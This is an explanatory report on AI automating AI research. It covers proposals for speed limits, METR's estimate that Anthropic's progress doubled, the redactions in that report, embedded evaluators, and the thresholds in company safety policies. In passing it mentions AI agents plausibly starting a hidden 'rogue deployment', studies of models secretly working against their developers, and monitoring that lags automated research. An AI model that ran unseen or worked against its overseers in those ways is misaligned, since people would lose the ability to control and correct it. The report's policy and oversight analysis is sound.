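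This result is only partly reassuring. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each additional point now helps research more than earlier points did. The threshold also depends on the ratio. At 1.9, the highest of the central values Chan and colleagues use, it falls to about 8%, so 9% would be enough. This comparison is loose because the two papers count research effort differently. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists called the calibration a first draft and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

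An acceleration could also be real but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that capabilities that help to improve algorithms are more likely to accelerate first than the broader ones that matter to the economy. That agrees with Salvaggio's point about verifiable tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts that end when AI has used up the improvements it is good at making. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

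Forecasters have found a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, and defined a tripling as two years with as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Such projects are therefore a useful test, since the two groups would nearly agree if AI outperformed people on them. But the study had only 18 participants,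 and the forecasts predate everything that companies reported in 2026.

### Whether safety can keep up

AI can speed up safety research as well as capability research, which is the best reason to doubt that safety will fall behind. Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem. Chan and colleagues accept the point for mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In biology, however, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

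Supervision could lag even where all the work is digital. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A day of research takes a model about 500,000 tokens, so AI systems of expert ability could do the work of some 20 million researchers, if they needed no more computing power than today's models. The true number could be ten times larger or smaller. If 5,000 people supervised all this work, each would be responsible for the work of 4,000 researchers. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* also treats the amount of research to be supervised as a danger specific to automation. AI could do some of the supervising, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and a flawed model could pass its flaws on to the successor it helps to build.

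Institutions depend on people at every step. Cunningham and colleagues expect legislation, regulation and democratic procedure to lag behind a rapid acceleration in AI, and think that faster change may be harder on workers who must switch jobs. They also expect a small technical lead to become a large difference in power.

The forecasters in METR's study disagreed most about how much damage this would do. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. People who agree about the pace can still disagree about the harm, so better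 measurements of pace would not be enough to settle the argument over a limit.

### What extra time would be worth

A limit gives developers more time, but they could use it to work on products, and rivals outside the agreement could use it to catch up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports work on restraint but warns that the options actually available may be worse than going ahead, even with a substantial risk from misaligned AI. It also disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. These objections are strong against a delay with no plan, but weaker against one that lasts until a company has finished a particular job, such as improving the monitoring of its research agents.

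Slowing down also delays benefits. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing years or decades sooner. Some people would die during a delay who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous people think AI is and how far ahead they count its benefits. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years unless an early catastrophe prevented them all. A one-year delay gives up 2% of the total, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points or more. A superforecaster who puts the chance of even a COVID-scale disaster below 0.5% should reject the delay, while an expert who puts it at 18% might well accept it. If the benefits are counted over 500 years, the required reduction falls to about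 0.2 points.

Physical bottlenecks weaken the arguments both for and against slowing AI development. If laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators hold back the effects of superhuman AI, as Chan and colleagues think they may, they hold back both the harm and the cures. Someone who cites these obstacles to dismiss the danger should also expect a slowdown to sacrifice fewer benefits. A limit on new frontier models would also leave existing models in use, so hospitals and companies could keep finding applications for them.

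### Three standards for an acceptable rate

A government that accepts the argument still has to choose a rate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, so the rate matters only because it determines when they reach that level. Most proposals limit the process more directly, by capping the rate at a fixed multiple of past progress, tying it to safety, or banning full recursive self-improvement.

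**A fixed multiple of past progress.** Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of their paper, calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Setting the limit at a fixed multiple of the past pace is the easiest standard to apply once the parties have agreed on a measure and a baseline. But we can't tell from the past pace whether it was safe, or whether doubling it would be dangerous.

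A multiple may also give little warning. With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress takes about 17 months to reach 2x, about 9 more to reach 4x and about 4 more to reach 8x. If an authority needed a year to confirm a breach at 2x and respond, progress would be at almost 8x by the time it acted.

Burtsev (2026) raises a deeper problem for a speed limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which adapts the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, each improvement in AI research leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Extra chips and staff can make progress fast while the number stays below 1, and self-improvement above 1 can start too slowly for anyone to notice. A speed limit could therefore restrain ordinary progress and miss the start of explosive self-improvement. Checking each company separately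 could also miss it, because companies that learn from one another can be above 1 as a group even if each is below 1 on its own. A defender of the speed limit can answer that institutions struggle with fast progress whatever its cause, and that self-improvement does little harm while it stays slow.

Burtsev's model suggests that a limit could also target the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With a reproduction number of 1.5, meaning each round of improvement produces 1.5 times the gain of the last, an initial gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if that delay is six months, and about fivefold if it is three months. Adding researchers or chips cannot raise growth above these maximums.

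**A rate tied to safety progress.** A limit could require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. Chan and colleagues give robust monitoring of automated research as an example of such a requirement. If capability were advancing at 3x and safety work at 1.5x, the permitted pace would be 1.5x, and it could rise as safety work sped up. This standard fits the purpose of a limit better than a fixed multiple does. But safety has no accepted unit comparable to points on a capability index, and most of the evidence would come from developers, who would have an incentive to choose tests they expect to pass. If safety work stalled, the standard would amount to a pause, and supporters who want that should say so openly.

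*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule permits no rate of full RSI. Unlike the bills to ban superintelligence, it concerns how developers build a system rather than how capable the system becomes. It requires no baseline or index, but it does require a definition of meaningful human approval, and the criteria for that remain unclear.

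The rule is a poor way to limit speed. As METR objects, progress may accelerate substantially before full automation. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, the whole process sped up more than fivefold with people still involved. Full automation might also bring no lasting acceleration, if diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power held it back. The better argument for the red line is that it helps people keep control. However fast the research moves, people who no longer take part in it lose the chance to notice problems and eventually the expertise to fix them.

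### Preparing to slow down

One response to this uncertainty is to build the means of slowing down now and decide later whether to use them. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations along these lines in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. They think there is good evidence that companies are moving rapidly toward full automation, but are less sure how much acceleration or danger will follow. They cannot rule out that jumps as large as the one at Claude Mythos, whose skill at hacking startled governments, might come every week or even every day. If that happened, a government that had waited for proof would have no time to design a way of slowing down.

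The Institute for Progress also argues that if AI causes serious disruption and no good policy is ready, public anger could lead to bad policies, such as broad bans on new data centers. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, supports the proposals by comparing AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake and hardly any instruments.

The comparison leaves out who would control the power to slow development. Chan and colleagues, who also want governments to prepare, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favored one. Reports on how much research AI is doing would be useful even if no acceleration came, but a legal power to halt research in a data center is riskier to create in advance, because a later government could use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

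## Measuring the pace inside a company

A government that wants to limit, or just measure, the pace of AI development depends on what companies reveal about their unreleased models. METR staff got an unusually close look at one company by working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress.

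The team was small, equal to about two and a half full-time people according to Bot Mutiny, but it saw a lot of internal information. METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample test tasks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code that teams produced. Anthropic also shared historical data on how efficiently its methods used computing power and data, surveys of its staff, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics fixed in advance but left out particularly sensitive ones.

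Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, gathered data and commented on the analysis. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. Their help probably kept METR from misreading the records, but it also gave Anthropic some influence over an assessment of itself. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and METR had no power to demand it.

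### How METR arrived at 1.9x

METR measured the pace on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to online notes by hugobowne, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which Anthropic joins to Epoch AI's public data. The two sets of scores have few links, so scores on the two scales aren't directly comparable.

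To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, called the break, and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. The result depends heavily on the choice of break when few models come after it. When Anthropic analyzed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the ratio was 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6. The ratio was higher with the later break because the second slope then depended on little more than one large jump.

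METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the reporters Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied its choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

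In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the report, METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project now believe in the doubling, but some disagreement remains. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Evaluators are more persuasive when they changed their minds after seeing the data than when they found what they had predicted, though they can still be wrong.

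The largest doubt is how far the acceleration extends to "messy" tasks without a clear definition of success. AECI favors work that a program or a language model can grade, so METR is less certain about these tasks. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that gains on the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world effects.

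Another reason for doubt is that comparing Anthropic with other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a less reliable guide to ability. Testing old and new models from several companies on questions none of them had seen could help to decide between these explanations.

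### Why unreleased models change the result

In the technical report on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small, but Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise ordinary.

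If a company always releases a model four months after training it, outsiders see the same slope as insiders, but four months late. At 30 points a year, the best internal model would be 10 points ahead of the best public one, and an acceleration that began in July would first show up in public models in November. If the company lengthens the delay, or never releases some of its models, the public trend also becomes flatter than the internal one.

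The dates need the same care as the scores. If an analyst dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, the time between them would look too short, and the pace would look faster than it was.

Companies also run their models with more computing power than outsiders do. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies use something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users. The figure is offhand, but a company can get more research out of the same model by running more copies of it for longer, an advantage that a test of the released model would not measure.

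### Computing power, AI and other causes

METR, which had the company's figures for many areas of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose training compute quadruples every year and this adds 8 points a year to the index, so the pace stays the same. For compute to explain a doubling of the pace, it would have to grow faster than it did in the baseline period.

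This finding concerns training, but research agents also need computing power to run. A company that buys chips for them is speeding up research through both AI and hardware. An agreement that treats the two differently would need a rule for classifying this spending.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. With an acceleration of 1.9x, AI would supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, the pace without AI would be about 1.06 times the old one. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so AI's share seems to have grown since.

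Most of the contribution comes from people who use AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work matters less so far, but METR saw signs that it will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The doubling therefore happened at the middle grade of automation, with people still in charge.

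METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant one in the supply of new algorithms, computing power for training and for experiments, or data. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. METR says there is a significant risk of further acceleration, but even if there are no bottlenecks, the pace need not keep rising. A company could continue at 2x for the whole year.

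### Why staff reports of 12x count for little

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service. People who used its most capable internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

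Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when the reported figure was 4x, explains that such a claim, taken literally, means the company would be indifferent between having AI and having employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It calls a gain of that size very unlikely. At 12x, each hour with AI would have to be worth 12 hours without it.

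Employees may instead have been thinking of the tasks they hand to AI. If AI speeds up the tasks that fill half of someone's working time by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1.85 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The company gains less than that if people then have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

METR considers the staff interviews and surveys, taken together, consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But they would probably also be consistent with a speedup of 1.5x or 3x, so they do little to narrow the range.

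### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR could state its broad conclusions freely, but its only recourse against a redaction was to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

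Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish gave a longer explanation in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argues that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could give competitors a road map and so worsen the risks that METR worries about. He also says that the information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

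The safety argument against publication is serious, because if some technique doubled one developer's pace, publishing it might double everyone's. The argument is weaker against showing the full report to a few people bound to secrecy, such as officials or a second group of evaluators. They could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary.

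Readers can see the index scores, including those of unreleased models, and fit other trend lines to them. But they cannot rerun the internal benchmarks, and they cannot follow the reasoning on bottlenecks because Anthropic removed that analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

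Zvi thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

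METR had criticized Anthropic's own account before. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

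METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original risk report alone. Anthropic then planned changes to the text, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. The review still recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, as well as other evidence that might give earlier warning.

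Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x.

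The public wording was accurate about that indicator, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3x. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

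Anthropic also regularly measures automation with its R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. Errors by those models would distort the trend less if they were consistent from month to month, but a newer model may apply the same definition differently.

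Two readings are also too few to show where the index is heading. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it reaches about 92% in February 2027. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that lies between the two, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Both curves assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads, which is doubtful.

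The share also doesn't show how much faster the company is making progress. If Claude led many small experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, the index would rise a lot while progress sped up only a little. Likewise, Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

| Measure at Anthropic | Value | What it describes |
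|---|---|---|
| AECI | 1.9x | Rate at which model scores rise, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Slack polls | 12x | Productivity that staff believe they have with the best internal model |
| Merged code | 8x | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| R&D Automation Index | 26% | Share of research and development that Claude leads |

All four values could be correct at once. Only AECI measures how fast capabilities improve. The other three describe possible causes of that improvement, so a limit based on any of them would restrict how a company works rather than how fast its models improve.

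McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks. The analysis would be more useful if it used the same measure and baseline as METR's, so that readers could compare the two.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

METR's study produced one measurement of the pace, at one company, after 11 weeks of work. A speed limit would need repeated measurements by the same method, and someone who could notice when a company changed its benchmarks or stopped recording something. Embedded evaluators could do both, and could also establish when a model finished training and when staff began using it.

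Outside evaluators had seen internal models before. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. McCandlish says METR's November study was also separate from Anthropic's embedded program and began well before it.

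The embedded program at Anthropic started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

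The terms for publication are better than those of the November study. Anthropic can't block METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and it can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the content. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The details that explain a speed-up may well be details of how the company builds its models, so the first report under the new terms will show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

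Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
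- In the highest tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is the only one there so far.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their access varies by evaluation and can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with researchers. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that their access is less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

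Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how the terms of access limit what an evaluator can report. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on what employees say could be an obstacle to studying pace, since explanations of why research sped up often come from the people who did the research.

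OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they probably won't produce a figure comparable to METR's 1.9x. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time, which TheZvi calls an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling value means the model is improving. Such data can help outsiders follow training progress, but OpenAI chose what to release.

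Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and experts have told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it takes no money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it access and free tokens. At Anthropic it used the tokens mostly to analyze data. Access may be more valuable than the tokens, because METR could not do the assessments without it.

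The financial conflict is clearer with Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it was talking to would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that depend financially on the company they evaluate, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with that company. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but because of the joint business group it does not meet the open letter's standard. Nonprofits avoid this conflict, but donations may not pay for permanent teams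 at every frontier developer.

### What outsiders can see without permission

Public capability indices and time horizons don't require a company's cooperation, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues used only public models and found rapid improvement in the abilities most relevant to AI research. These measures also cover several companies at once, which no study done inside companies has managed for the pace of progress. However, they cannot measure how much of the improvement came from AI, and they exclude models a company has trained but not released.

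The public indices may also emphasize the wrong skills. Todd's best guess is that mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts over many steps. He thinks those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. This is inconvenient for outsiders because Anthropic owns most of its tests. If he had to choose one benchmark, he would take METR's time horizon, which outsiders can measure for any released model until the tasks become too easy.

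Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose some information. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A company has a stronger reason to be careful in such a filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But the law is meant to protect investors, so it doesn't require a measurement of pace that a regulator could use, and private companies don't have to make such a filing.

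Outsiders can also observe large data centers and estimate how much computing power a company has. But METR found that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so an observer who watched only for faster growth in computing power could have missed the doubling.

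## Thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic had set a threshold for its own pace before METR measured it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds concerns automated research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because faster AI progress could quickly lead to dangers in the other fields.

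### How Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also count it as met if there were "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to advance at double the baseline rate.
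- It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it observed before AI contributed significantly to research, where "extended" means at least three model generations. Using the fastest extended rate keeps a slow year from serving as the baseline. But Anthropic doesn't specify dates, an index, or how long the doubled pace has to last. It also doesn't explain how confident an expectation must be or how far into the future it may reach.

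The policy's February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording in April to specify the rate of progress (Anthropic, 2026).

The two meanings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two baseline years of progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain. If computing power only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress.

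Cotra, who works at METR, extends this reasoning to the researchers. They need computing power to test their ideas, so adding labor alone has diminishing effects. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it would take four to nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.4x and overall progress by 1.2x. A company could therefore cross a productivity threshold of 2x long before it crossed Anthropic's threshold.

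Cotra notes that her tenfold figure fits the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak support because the polls were done with little care. Her calculation also gives anyone who finds a tenfold gain in labor implausible a reason to doubt that AI doubled the pace.

### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic's own experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway. The same two officers who judge whether the company has crossed a threshold can also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds.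 The board must approve these changes.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and systematically test its models' alignment. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole. Developers should be able to argue strongly that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

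None of this by itself requires Anthropic to slow down, but the policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it would delay development and deployment. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations, its commitments are meant to ensure that it follows them too. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

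The firmest consequence is that once Anthropic concludes a model has crossed the line, it may not publish a heavily redacted risk report about that model without a full external review. At least one reviewer must see each section of the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. However, the duty applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed the line, so any dispute over that conclusion also affects whether the review is required.

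### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the "Critical" level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement took one fifth as long as in 2024. The High level called for stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group advised OpenAI's leadership, which made the decisions.

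The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. The first applied when the use of a model had substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but it set no minimum time that the acceleration had to last. The second applied when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google's internal councils oversaw the response, which included stronger protection against theft.

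The companies all said they had a threshold for AI research, but their 2025 policies set it at different levels. A developer moving at a steady 2x would have met Google's example and might have met Anthropic's definition, while OpenAI's measure of Critical acceleration required 5x. Crossing OpenAI's threshold also had a more drastic consequence. The companies may have revised their policies since.

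### The dispute over Anthropic's line

Anthropic's public position changed several times in three months. In August, it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to TheZvi. That estimate was below the 2x threshold but did not rule out a 2x speed-up.

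On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing for its share sale to warn that it might soon meet its own definition. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) translates a longer passage in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*. Anthropic attributed the warning to its internal assessments and its expectations for future, not current, models. Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached its threshold, but it disclosed that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

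METR published its estimate of 1.9x three days later. The next day Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This was her own opinion, not METR's, and she had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted report.

The policy's wording gives her considerable support. Anthropic counts what it expects as well as what it observes, so its distinction between current and future models doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. A confident expectation that the next models will double the pace would meet the condition about pace. The condition about the cause is also easy to meet, because Anthropic asks only whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

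Other parts of the policy's wording favor Anthropic. The central estimate is 1.9x, and METR's baseline may not be the fastest extended period before AI contributed. If progress over an earlier run of three generations was 20% faster than that baseline, the factor falls to about 1.6x. Further acceleration must also seem likely, but METR found only a "significant risk" of it. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the policy, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

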